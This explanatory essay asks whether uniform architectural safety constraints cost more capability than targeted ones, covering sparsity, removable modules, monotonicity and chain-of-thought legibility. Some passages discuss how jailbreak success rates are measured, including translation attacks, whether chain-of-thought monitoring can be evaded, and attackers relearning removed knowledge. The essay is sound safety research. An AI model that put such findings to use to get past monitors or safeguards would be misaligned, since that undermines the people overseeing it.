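# Whether uniform architectural safety constraints cost more than targeted ones

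## What is constrained, and how cost and benefit are measured

An architectural constraint restricts the structure of a neural network, including its weights, its connections, or the routes that information can take through it. Examples include setting most of the weights to zero and forcing long reasoning to pass through text that people can read. Training a network to refuse dangerous requests is not an architectural constraint, because it changes which outputs earn a reward and leaves the structure as it was. Researchers impose architectural constraints to make a network safer or more interpretable, which means that people can more easily work out how it arrives at its outputs. These constraints usually make the network somewhat less capable.

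A constraint can cover the whole network or only the parts that seem to need it. Testing whether the narrower version costs less, as one would naturally expect, requires defining what the parts are, what counts as a cost, and what the constraint is for. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It computes these probabilities from its weights, which are numbers learned in training and then fixed, and its activations, which are numbers it calculates anew for each input.

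The embedding is a table of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the work of one layer as a sum:

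stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how relevant the other available positions are and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to bring the results back to the width of the stream. Each intermediate number is a neuron. MLP layers often supply stored facts, while attention mostly moves and combines information already in the stream.

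The small model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, six attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. About 39 million of its 67 million weights are in the embedding table. A constraint on "all the weights" that left out the embeddings would therefore miss more than half of this model, although the share is much smaller in large models.

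A component is any part of a model that researchers can constrain or remove separately, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Because components add their outputs to a common stream, researchers can ablate one, setting its activity to zero or to its average, and see what changes. But a component may not correspond to a single function. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to constrain one concept without affecting the others.

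### Uniform and targeted constraints

A uniform constraint applies to every part of the network, or to all of its computation. The clearest case is the sparse training that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix, including the embeddings, to zero, so that each matrix keeps the same fraction of its connections. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

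A targeted constraint applies only to chosen layers, heads, neurons, modules or steps. Targeting by component could mean, for example, making attention sparse and leaving the MLP layers and embeddings dense. It requires some reason to think that the chosen component is the one that matters.

Targeting by data starts instead with a body of knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds small modules beside each MLP layer and directs what the network learns from certain data, such as virology papers, mainly into one set of modules. The developer can later remove that set. Because the developer decides beforehand where the virology knowledge should go, nobody has to search the network for it, but someone has to label the documents that are about virology.

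A constraint can also apply only at particular steps of the computation or on particular tasks. A transformer can do a limited amount of work in sequence before it has to produce a token, so sufficiently long reasoning must go through its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Requiring every intermediate result to be readable would be a uniform constraint. The constraint is targeted if reasoning has to appear as text only at certain points, or only on tasks where a hidden plan would be dangerous, even though it singles out no head or neuron.

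### What a constraint costs

The most basic measure of capability is the loss. A language model in training predicts each next token, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3.00 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3), or about 1 in 20. Researchers usually compare losses on text they kept out of training, so that memorised passages don't make the model look more capable than it is.

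Few people can say whether the difference between a raw loss of 3.00 and 3.03 is trivial or serious. Benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, are closer to what users care about, but they can miss a decline in ability. A small model that scores near chance on a hard benchmark has little further to fall, and a strong model near the top of an easy one can get worse without losing points. Roland and colleagues, whose models range from 26 million to 5 billion parameters, rely on loss. They regard it as a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks but concede that it may not capture everything.

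Compute is a more telling currency. One can train the constrained model for longer, or make it bigger, until it matches an unconstrained one, and report the extra compute. Gao and colleagues put the figure for their sparse models at 100 to 1,000 times, for training and for use. The alternative is to keep the constrained model as it is and find the point at which an unconstrained model, the baseline, had the same loss. Roland and colleagues call the result the compute ratio. Let L(s) be the baseline's loss after a fraction s of its training, and let L⁻¹ be the inverse, which takes a loss and returns the fraction of training at which the baseline reached it. Then

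compute ratio = L⁻¹(final loss of the constrained model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means no cost. A ratio of 0.5 means that the constrained model ended where the baseline had been halfway through.

Suppose that the baseline's loss is L(s) = 2 + s^(−0.3), where s is the fraction of training compute used. The baseline finishes training at s = 1 with a loss of 3.00, and a constrained model finishes at 3.03. Solving 2 + s^(−0.3) = 3.03 gives s = 1.03^(−1/0.3), or about 0.91, so the baseline reached the constrained model's final loss with 9% of its training left. The 1% increase in loss is therefore equivalent to wasting 9% of the compute, because the curve is nearly flat late in training and small improvements there take a lot of compute.

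The 2 in the formula is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove because text is never fully predictable. Its value affects the ratio. For example, the curve 2.5 + 0.5 × s^(−0.3) also ends at 3.00, but on that curve a final loss of 3.03 gives a ratio of 0.82. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) estimates the irreducible loss from its loss measurements. Roland and colleagues leave it out of their fitted curve, so that any positive loss corresponds to some finite amount of training, and a variant that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

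Real curves can be steeper than the invented one. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the weights of their small model as a sum of simple pieces and measured how much performance remained when they ran the model on those pieces with various subsets switched off. The original had a loss of 2.71. A version with a loss of 2.72 recovered 82.4% of the original's training compute, a version at 2.84 recovered 26.9%, and a version at 2.94, about 8% above the original, recovered 11.8%. These figures describe a decomposition rather than a constraint, but the arithmetic is the same. In both cases, comparing such percentages across models assumes that the original models used their compute about equally well, which Bushnaq and colleagues warn may not be true.

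The compute ratio is also sensitive to training details unrelated to architecture. In a single-run check at 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues changed only how the baseline accumulated corrections from successive batches before each weight update. The baseline's ratio fell to 0.95 on general text and to 0.76 on the specialised domains. A difference of a few hundredths between two constraints is therefore weak evidence unless everything else in the training matched. The ratio also depends on the dataset. A targeted constraint may have no effect on performance on general text but greatly reduce it on computer code, and a single average would hide this.

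The ratio also doesn't always translate into a single figure for extra compute. If a constraint demands 100 times the compute at every scale, its ratio is 0.01. If the penalty grows with scale, the figure depends on the compute budget at which it is measured. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares models trained on filtered data with baselines trained on various compute budgets, and finds such a growing penalty: the filtered models improve more slowly with compute on the removed subject. That slowdown was intended, but on general text it would be a drawback, and small experiments would understate it.

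### What a constraint achieves

Interpretability is usually measured by the size of a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that suffices for a given behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still reach a fixed standard (a loss of 0.15) with everything else frozen at its average activity. They then counted the connections and took the geometric mean over the tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result. Their circuit for the quotation marks has nine connections. Sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with equal loss. Gao and colleagues rightly call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, since a small circuit can still contain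 neurons that nobody can interpret.

For resistance to misuse, researchers report the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. This rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one type of attack, translating requests into rarely used languages, on three models. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers also read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

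The number of attempts also matters. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests, without any attack, to the model Llama 2. Under the stricter judge, it complied with none of the requests when asked once, but with half of them when they took 100 answers to each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately. They liken comparisons that are common in tests of AI systems to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which no one would accept.

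Removed knowledge needs a different test, because a model can do badly on a subject and then relearn it quickly. Roland and colleagues first compute the compute ratio on the forbidden subject, where a lower ratio is now better. They then train the model further on a small sample of the forbidden material (512 passages, or about half a million tokens, in their main experiments), keep the version with the lowest loss, and compute the ratio again. If the ratio rises sharply, the constraint had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The sample is small because the test represents an attacker with limited resources. With much more data, even a model that never saw the subject would partly catch up. A ratio of zero is not a realistic target. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because predicting such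 a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

The remaining benefit is that a monitor, which can be a person or a second AI system, can follow what a model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Researchers have proposed several rival scores for it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). They grade only correct answers to hard questions, where the model probably had to reason in writing. Five models from 2025 scored between 95% and 100%.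 The grades describe default behaviour and would not expose a model that was trying to hide something.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores how well a monitor detects a cause that the experimenters introduced. They alter the input to make the model more likely to pass a task, then measure the share of passes that the monitor attributes to the alteration. They divide this by the share of passes that the alteration caused and cap the score at 1.

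Opaque serial depth measures how much unwritten reasoning an architecture permits, not how much a model does, which makes it convenient for judging architectures. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, defines a version that anyone can calculate from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run, before training starts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two proxies, how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. It calls both imperfect and finds that some architectural changes improve performance without a chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in its tests of models before release,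 so high scores from 2025 may not hold for newer systems.

These scales cannot be converted into one another. Suppose that one constraint makes circuits 16 times smaller and another halves the attack success rate. Comparing them requires knowing how many attacks a smaller circuit prevents, which depends on whether anybody uses the circuit to find and repair a weakness. The scales can also move in opposite directions. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may comply with a request for a dangerous protocol but produce nonsense, which a crude judge will record as a successful attack. A model may also do harm even when its reasoning is perfectly readable. Roland and colleagues, who weigh removal against general performance, running costs and complexity, conclude that the objectives "cannot be reduced to a single metric" and that priorities depend on the use.

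One way to compare constraints is to hold either cost or benefit fixed and measure the other. Gao and colleagues match a sparse and a dense model on loss and then compare their circuits. A similar comparison of uniform and targeted constraints would apply each to the same model for the same purpose, adjust them until they achieve the same benefit on the same scale, and compare their costs. Few experiments do this. The sparse models of Gao and colleagues and the removable modules of Roland and colleagues come from separate studies with different data and aims, so the far higher cost of the sparse models is not, by itself, evidence that uniform constraints cost more.

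## Why a narrower constraint should cost less, and when it does not

A short proof supports the expectation that a narrow constraint costs less than a broad one. Take a network of fixed size and a rule that can apply to each component separately, such as "at most one weight in ten may be nonzero". Let U be the set of networks that obey the rule in every component, and T the set of networks that obey it at least in a few chosen components. Any network in U is also in T, since a network that obeys the rule everywhere obeys it in the chosen places too. It follows that

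lowest training loss in T ≤ lowest training loss in U

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) points out that image-recognition networks form nested sets of this kind. A fully connected network links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. In a locally connected network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and a convolutional network must also use the same weights on every patch. Each of these networks can express anything that the more constrained ones can.

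The proof assumes that both constraints apply the same rule, equally strictly, to the same network. It can't be used to rank a sparse network against one with removable modules, because neither set of allowed networks contains the other. It also covers only the lowest training loss that any allowed network could reach, not whether training finds that network or whether the constraint achieves its purpose.

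### The price of a constraint

The inequality allows the saving to be anything from zero to the whole cost of the uniform constraint. A finer measure is the shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier, which is the loss saved by relaxing a constraint slightly, per unit of relaxation. If constraint i caps some quantity at a limit cᵢ, and L* is the lowest loss possible under all the limits together, the price is

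λᵢ = −∂L*/∂cᵢ

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that a constraint the solution satisfies with room to spare has a Lagrange multiplier, λ, of zero. If a weight would settle at 0.4 anyway, capping it at 1 does not raise the loss, so raising the cap does not lower it. In a convex problem (roughly, one whose loss surface has a single valley), raising a cap by d lowers the loss by at most λ × d, however large d is. Removing a constraint whose multiplier is zero therefore does not lower the loss.

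Because neural networks have loss surfaces with many valleys, a constraint's multiplier describes only the effect of small changes around the current solution. A constraint with a multiplier of zero may still block the way to a better solution further away. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) gives some reason to use multipliers anyway. Its bounds imply that solutions found through multipliers approximate those of the original constrained problem better when the model is more flexible.

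Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, give each layer its own penalty weight for departing from equivariance, which here means that if the input rotates, the output rotates with it. They build each layer as a symmetric part plus γ times an unrestricted part, and the strict constraint sets γ to zero in every layer. During training, a layer's penalty weight rises as long as its γ is above zero. A second version of the method lets each layer depart from symmetry in proportion to its penalty weight.

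On motion-capture recordings of a person running, the strictly symmetric network had a prediction error of 35.3 (in hundredths), and the relaxed network, which allowed exceptions to symmetry, had 23.8. Most of the allowed deviation from symmetry was in the early layers. On recordings of walking, the error fell much less, from 8.5 ± 1.0 to 7.4. This is a direct comparison on the same task, although the relaxed network has additional weights. However, the aim was accuracy, and the relaxed network would have failed if exact symmetry had been a safety requirement.

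### A constraint that the network can get around

A targeted constraint can add little task loss for the wrong reason, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose two components of a network produce outputs x and y, the task loss is (x + y − 3)², and the unwanted quantity is x + y. With no constraint, the network reaches zero loss and the unwanted quantity is 3.

If x is capped at 1, the network sets y to 2, so the loss is still zero and the unwanted quantity is still 3. Capping both x and y at 1 gives a loss of (2 − 3)² = 1 and lowers the unwanted quantity to 2. The targeted cap has a lower task loss only because it doesn't reduce the unwanted quantity. The computation is rerouted from the constrained component to the unconstrained one. A stricter cap on x would not help, because if x can't exceed −10, y becomes 13. Any method of lowering the total to 2 gives a loss of 1, so targeting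 has no advantage when the benefit is equal.

The effect of loosening one cap also depends on the other cap. With both in place, raising the cap on x to 1.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.81, which fits a marginal reduction of 2 per unit. With no cap on y, the marginal reduction is zero. A researcher who tested each cap alone would find that neither increases the loss and might wrongly conclude that the two together don't either.

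Suppose instead that the unwanted quantity is x alone. Capping x at 1 then limits it to 1 at no loss. Capping y as well would add a loss of 1 for no further benefit, so targeting is better here. The task loss is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure the unwanted quantity again after training the constrained network. Real networks probably fall between the two cases, because the unconstrained components have limited capacity to take over what the constrained ones did. Even without retraining, later components can partly compensate for one that researchers have switched off, which is called self-repair.

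### Larger sets do not guarantee better networks

Training adjusts a network in small steps and may miss the best network that a constraint allows. Manolache and colleagues trained strictly symmetric networks to predict the motion of interacting particles. Direct training gave an error of 0.0056. When they started with a flexible network and gradually tightened the constraint, the final network was just as symmetric and had an error of 0.0038. About a third of the error under direct training therefore came from the training method, not the constraint. Some of the reported performance penalty of uniform constraints may have the same cause, and better training methods could remove it.

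A constraint can also steer training towards networks that do better on new data. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) compared a small convolutional network with a fully connected one large enough to contain it. Training can bring the loss on the training images close to zero with or without the convolutional constraint, so the nested-set proof holds. But on new images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the constrained network classified about 72% correctly and the unconstrained one about 55%.

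They then copied the weights of the convolutional network into the larger one at various points and continued training without the constraint. Even a copy made before any training reached about 62.5% accuracy. A copy made after about 20 of the 150 passes through the data ended up more accurate than the convolutional network itself. The constraint evidently helped most early in training, which suggests targeting by time, with a rule imposed at the start and lifted later. For a safety property that would be risky, because nothing would then force the finished network to follow the rule.

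In some domains the advantage of a constraint grows with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is compute and γ depends on the architecture, and γ was larger for networks with built-in symmetry than for unconstrained ones. If two exponents differ by 0.1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio between the losses by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Adding a penalty for asymmetry to the loss of an unconstrained network did not seem to bring the same benefit. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, also found that symmetric networks did better at every compute budget they tried, on a problem of colliding rigid bodies, but unconstrained networks could match their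 data efficiency by training for long enough on transformed copies of the examples.

These constraints help because they match the task. The physics of a molecule doesn't depend on its orientation. Most proposed safety constraints have no such basis. Nothing about language implies that a good model of it has few nonzero weights, so there is little reason to expect sparsity to help in the same way.

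### Running time, and properties that allow no exceptions

The proof covers loss but not running time. Symmetric networks often leave part of a graphics processor idle, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured compute in processor hours. The symmetric networks kept their advantage. Other symmetric designs fare worse. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) reports that an ordinary network trained towards symmetry through its loss matches or beats constrained networks, while running up to 10 times faster and training up to 2.5 times faster.

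Both comparisons are between constrained and unconstrained networks, but the same concern applies when comparing uniform constraints with targeted ones. Processors are fastest on large, regular blocks of numbers, so a network with one pattern repeated in every layer may run faster than a network with a looser rule and scattered exceptions, even though the looser rule permits a lower loss. Roland and colleagues avoid this problem in GRAM because its removable modules just make each MLP layer wider.

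A partial constraint is useless for some properties. A Lipschitz bound limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes. It is calculated by multiplying the bounds of successive layers, so a single unbounded layer destroys it. Similarly, the symmetry guarantee that Manolache and colleagues prove depends on the largest γ in the network, so the loosest layer determines the guarantee for the whole network. In such cases a narrower constraint cannot replace the uniform one, and the only choice is how strict to make it.

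### The dispute over the alignment tax

Safety researchers call the capability given up for safety the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on general tests after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complex a method is to implement, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. The broader definition suits structural constraints better, since they can require changes to the whole training process even when the final scores hardly move.

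Much of the debate about structural methods has been about gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Critics worried that it would repeat the history of modular networks, which were never widely adopted because a single network can share its parameters across everything it learns. Virology papers and cookbooks both use grammar, for example, so a network split into separate compartments has to learn it more than once.

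Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found evidence for this worry in *Memorization Sinks*. They wanted to confine memorised passages to particular neurons, which a developer could then delete. In each MLP layer, they let repeated passages update one group of neurons and all other text update the rest. Even with all its neurons in place, the resulting model had a clearly worse loss on new text than a standard model. The two groups were also not cleanly separated. They had come to depend on each other during training, so deleting the memorisation neurons made the loss worse still.

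Defenders of gradient routing reply that a developer need only impose structure where it matters for safety, and can let the rest of the network share parameters freely. Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative that takes this approach. All text updates a shared group of neurons, and each repeated passage also activates its own small set. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing those sets closed more than half of the gap in loss between memorised and new passages, and the loss on new text matched that of standard training. Each scheme was compared with standard training rather than with the other, so the results don't show how much performance each would lose for the same amount of forgetting.

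GRAM also keeps a large shared core, which in the main experiments still learned from about half of the specialised batches. In a model with 26 million parameters, its compute ratio on general stories was 0.94, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. The core stayed close to the baseline in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that gives every domain its own module and has no shared core. It did poorly when some domains had much less data than others, because each module had to learn basic language from its own share. This is fairly direct evidence that the shared core matters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that another form of gradient routing had a similarly modest effect, slowing the learning of general knowledge by 6% in a model of 254 million parameters.

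The critics seem to be right about strict separation but too pessimistic about selective separation, at least in models of this size. Roland and colleagues have not applied GRAM to production models. Complexity is still an obstacle, and they acknowledge that leading developers may prefer to avoid the extra engineering.

### Total cost

A low alignment tax does not settle which constraint is cheaper overall, because a targeted constraint brings two costs that a uniform one largely avoids. Someone has to find the right components, and may miss some:

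total cost = capability lost + cost of localisation + expected harm from missed components

The last term is the chance of missing each component times the harm that would result, summed over all components. Suppose a uniform constraint costs 10 million dollars in lost capability, a targeted one costs 2 million, and localisation costs another 3 million. If a miss would do 100 million dollars of harm, the targeted constraint is cheaper only when the chance of a miss is below (10 − 2 − 3)/100, or 5%. These figures are invented, and in practice the harm is the hardest to estimate. For a very harmful capability, even a large saving in performance justifies only a very small chance of a miss.

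Localisation can be expensive even when it means sorting documents rather than searching through neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who discarded everything it flagged would lose over 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones, reducing the loss of data but increasing the expected harm. More searching is worthwhile as long as an extra dollar spent on it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar.

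The search may also have to be repeated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of a model's components while further training changes the model. It finds that gradient-based methods, which indicate how training is about to change each weight, can identify some of the components that will matter later. Rerouting makes this harder because the constraint itself changes where the computation happens. In the toy problem, the unconstrained network might have settled on x = 3 and y = 0. A thorough search would then have attributed the whole unwanted quantity to x and none to y, but y takes over as soon as x is capped.

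## Monotonicity in every layer or in selected ones

A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. A program that values houses should be monotone in floor area, for example, because an extra square metre should not make a house cheaper. If x ≥ y means that every entry of the vector x is at least as large as the same entry of y, the condition is

x ≥ y implies f(x) ≥ f(y)

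Monotone networks are attractive for safety because they are easier to predict. Additional signs of danger in a request could not lower a monotone risk score. Developers can guarantee monotonicity by forbidding negative weights. This rule applies to each layer separately, so they can use it across a whole network or in only part of one.

The guarantee can be shown one neuron at a time. A neuron computes σ(w · x + b), where w contains its weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is its activation function, a simple nonlinear function. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower the weighted sum. If σ also never decreases, the neuron's output cannot fall. The next layer then receives inputs no lower than before, so the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the final output. Biases can have either sign because they do not change with the input. The guarantee holds for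 every possible input. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) points out that a penalty for non-monotone behaviour during training does not provide this guarantee, because it acts only on data like the training examples.

### What a fully monotone network gives up

A monotone network cannot negate its inputs. Suppose one input is 1 when a review contains the word "good" and another is 1 when it contains "not". A classifier should score "good" highly and "not good" poorly, so its output has to fall when the second input rises, which can't happen in a monotone network. Adding a third input that is 1 when "not" is absent solves the problem, because the score can rise with that input. Negation is still possible, but it has to happen before the constrained part of the network.

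Ruling out negative weights causes a less obvious loss in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying ReLU to the result keeps it convex. A ReLU network without negative weights can therefore represent accelerating returns but not diminishing ones, however large it is.

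*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of the square root, which is monotone but not convex between 0 and 1. Suppose a convex network N stays within e of the square root on this interval. Then N(0) is at most e and N(1) is at most 1 + e. Because N is convex, N(1/4) lies on or below the straight line between those two bounds, so it is at most 1/4 + e. The square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so N(1/4) must also be at least 1/2 − e, which means e is at least 1/8.

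Other activations avoid this. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of threshold units, which output 1 above some level and 0 below it, can approximate any continuous monotone function. Two layers cannot fit even these three points: 0 at (2, 0), 0 at (0, 2) and 1 at (1, 1). Without the sign rule, two layers could fit any dataset. However, threshold units are hard to train because their slope is zero almost everywhere, so practitioners used smooth versions that level off at both ends. These are also hard to train, though less so, and a network built from them can't continue a rising trend beyond a fixed ceiling.

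### A better way to impose the same rule

Sartor and colleagues show that much of this loss comes from the way the rule is imposed. ReLU is flat on the left. Its mirror image, min(z, 0), is flat on the right. Alternating the two from layer to layer gives a network that can build a step:

ReLU(min(αx − 0.5, 0) + 1)

With α = 10, this is 0 for x below −0.05 and 1 for x above 0.05, and a larger α makes the step steeper. Four layers that alternate in this way, with no negative weights, can approximate any monotone function.

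A network with ReLU in every layer and no *positive* weights is also monotone if it has an even number of layers, since each layer reverses the order and two reversals cancel. Reversing the signs of the weights on both sides of a ReLU has the same effect as replacing it with its mirror image. By the same reasoning as before, four layers without positive weights can therefore approximate any monotone function, while networks without negative weights can produce only convex functions, however many layers they have. Both rules apply to every weight, but banning negative weights restricts the network far more.

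For practical use, Sartor and colleagues drop the sign rule and let the sign of each weight choose the activation. They split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and compute

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

When x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns the fall into a rise. The layer is monotone whatever its weights, so ordinary training methods work. On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, this design had a squared error of 7.34, compared with 10.31 for a network with non-negative weights and sigmoids, which level off at both ends. It predicted heart disease with 94% accuracy, compared with 89% for the other network. On three other datasets the differences were small. All the methods compared guarantee monotonicity, so the results show how much performance is lost by imposing it clumsily, not how much is lost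 by requiring it at all.

Only some inputs in these datasets have a known direction of effect (2 of 13 in the heart disease dataset and 8 of 280 in the blog dataset). This suggests targeting by input, requiring monotonicity only in those features.

### Ten exceptions for a thousand inputs

Even where a monotone network can represent a function, it may need to be enormous. The evidence comes from Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A general Boolean circuit has AND, OR and NOT gates, while a monotone circuit has only AND and OR gates and can compute every monotone function but no others.

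NOT gates can make a circuit much smaller even when the function it computes is monotone. One example is deciding whether n workers can each be given a different one of n jobs, with an input for each pair indicating whether the worker can do the job. This function is monotone because teaching a worker a new skill never turns a yes into a no. General circuits can compute it with a number of gates that grows only as a fixed power of n, but Alexander Razborov proved in 1985 that monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, need at least about n^(log n). In 1988, Éva Tardos found another monotone function for which the gap is exponential, and *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) proves an exponential gap for the workers and jobs as well. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Srinivasan and Yehudayoff, 2025) shows similar gaps for very shallow circuits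 that add and multiply numbers.

A complete ban on negation can therefore be ruinous, but a few exceptions are enough to avoid most of the damage. In the late 1950s, A. A. Markov worked out exactly how many NOT gates a function needs. Start with all inputs at 0, switch them on one at a time, and count the steps at which some output drops from 1 to 0. Let d be the largest count for any order of switching. Sung (1998), in *On Negation-Limited Circuit Complexity*, states the theorem as

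NOT gates needed = ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n inputs there are only n steps, so d is at most n, and ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ gates suffice for any function or set of functions.

For n = 1,000, log₂(1,001) is about 9.97, so 10 NOT gates suffice. The hardest case is an inverter, a circuit that outputs the opposite of each of its 1,000 inputs. One output drops at every step, so d = 1,000 and all 10 gates are necessary. A function with a single output can drop at most every other step, so d is at most 500 and 9 NOT gates suffice.

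These 10 gates are also affordable. Fischer, in *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Networks*, shows how to rebuild any circuit of C gates with ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ NOT gates and a total size of at most

2C + a term of order n² log² n

The construction first sorts the inputs with AND and OR gates, so that all the 1s come first. A NOT gate on the middle position shows whether fewer than half of the inputs are on. More AND and OR gates then select the half of the list where the 1s end, and the next NOT gate tests the middle of that half. Each test halves what is left, so 10 NOT gates are enough for up to 1,023 inputs.

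The circuit now has the negation of "at least k inputs are on" for every k, and it uses these negations to recover the opposite of each input. Input i is off exactly when, for every k, either fewer than k inputs are on in total or at least k are on among the others. After that, Fischer's construction needs no further NOT gates and at most twice as many AND and OR gates as the original circuit had gates. *Improved construction of negation-limited circuits* (Beals, 1995) later gave an inverter with on the order of n log n gates. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that reduces the extra term from about 100 million gates to about 10,000.

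Allowing a few errors reduces the number of NOT gates further. *Learning circuits with few negations* (Blais, Canonne and colleagues, 2014) shows that about ½ log₂ n NOT gates, plus a constant, are enough to be right on 99% of inputs, and that almost every function needs that many. If the 1,000 input bits are random, 99% of the time between 459 and 541 of them are on. The circuit can output 0 for any other count, which leaves at most 42 drops, so six NOT gates are enough.

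However, a circuit with fewer NOT gates than the full allowance may have to be much larger. Andrades (2026), in *Circuit complexity of CLIQUE with a logarithmic negation budget*, studies the problem of deciding whether a network of n people contains a group of n/2 who all know one another. The circuit has one input for each pair of people, so Fischer's allowance is about 2 log₂ n. Andrades proves that polynomial-size circuits need at least about a quarter of that many NOT gates, and reports that a language model, given this proof and another one, raised the bound to almost the whole allowance. Nobody knows whether polynomial-size circuits exist for this problem even with unlimited NOT gates, so the result does not prove that the lack of NOT gates makes the problem hard.

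This result is about as favourable to targeted constraints as theory could be on circuit size, but less favourable on safety. A circuit with no NOT gates is monotone by construction, which anyone can check by looking at the list of gates. A circuit with a single NOT gate may still compute a monotone function, but someone has to prove that separately. Allowing exceptions therefore saves an enormous number of gates but gives up the guarantee that was the reason for the constraint.

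### How far the analogy with neural networks holds

Mikulincer and Reichman show that the exponential gap also holds for neural networks. They extend Tardos's function from inputs of zeros and ones to all numbers in between. An unrestricted network of threshold units can approximate the extended function as closely as one likes with a number of neurons polynomial in the number of inputs, d. A monotone network, which has no negative weights, needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some fixed α above zero, to keep its error below 1/2. The proof assumes that a small monotone network exists and replaces each of its neurons with a small monotone circuit. This would yield a small monotone circuit for Tardos's function, which cannot exist.

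So the argument against a total ban applies to neural networks, at least in the worst case. But Tardos built the function to be difficult, and nothing suggests that predicting text resembles it. The theorem also covers only which networks exist, not which ones training finds.

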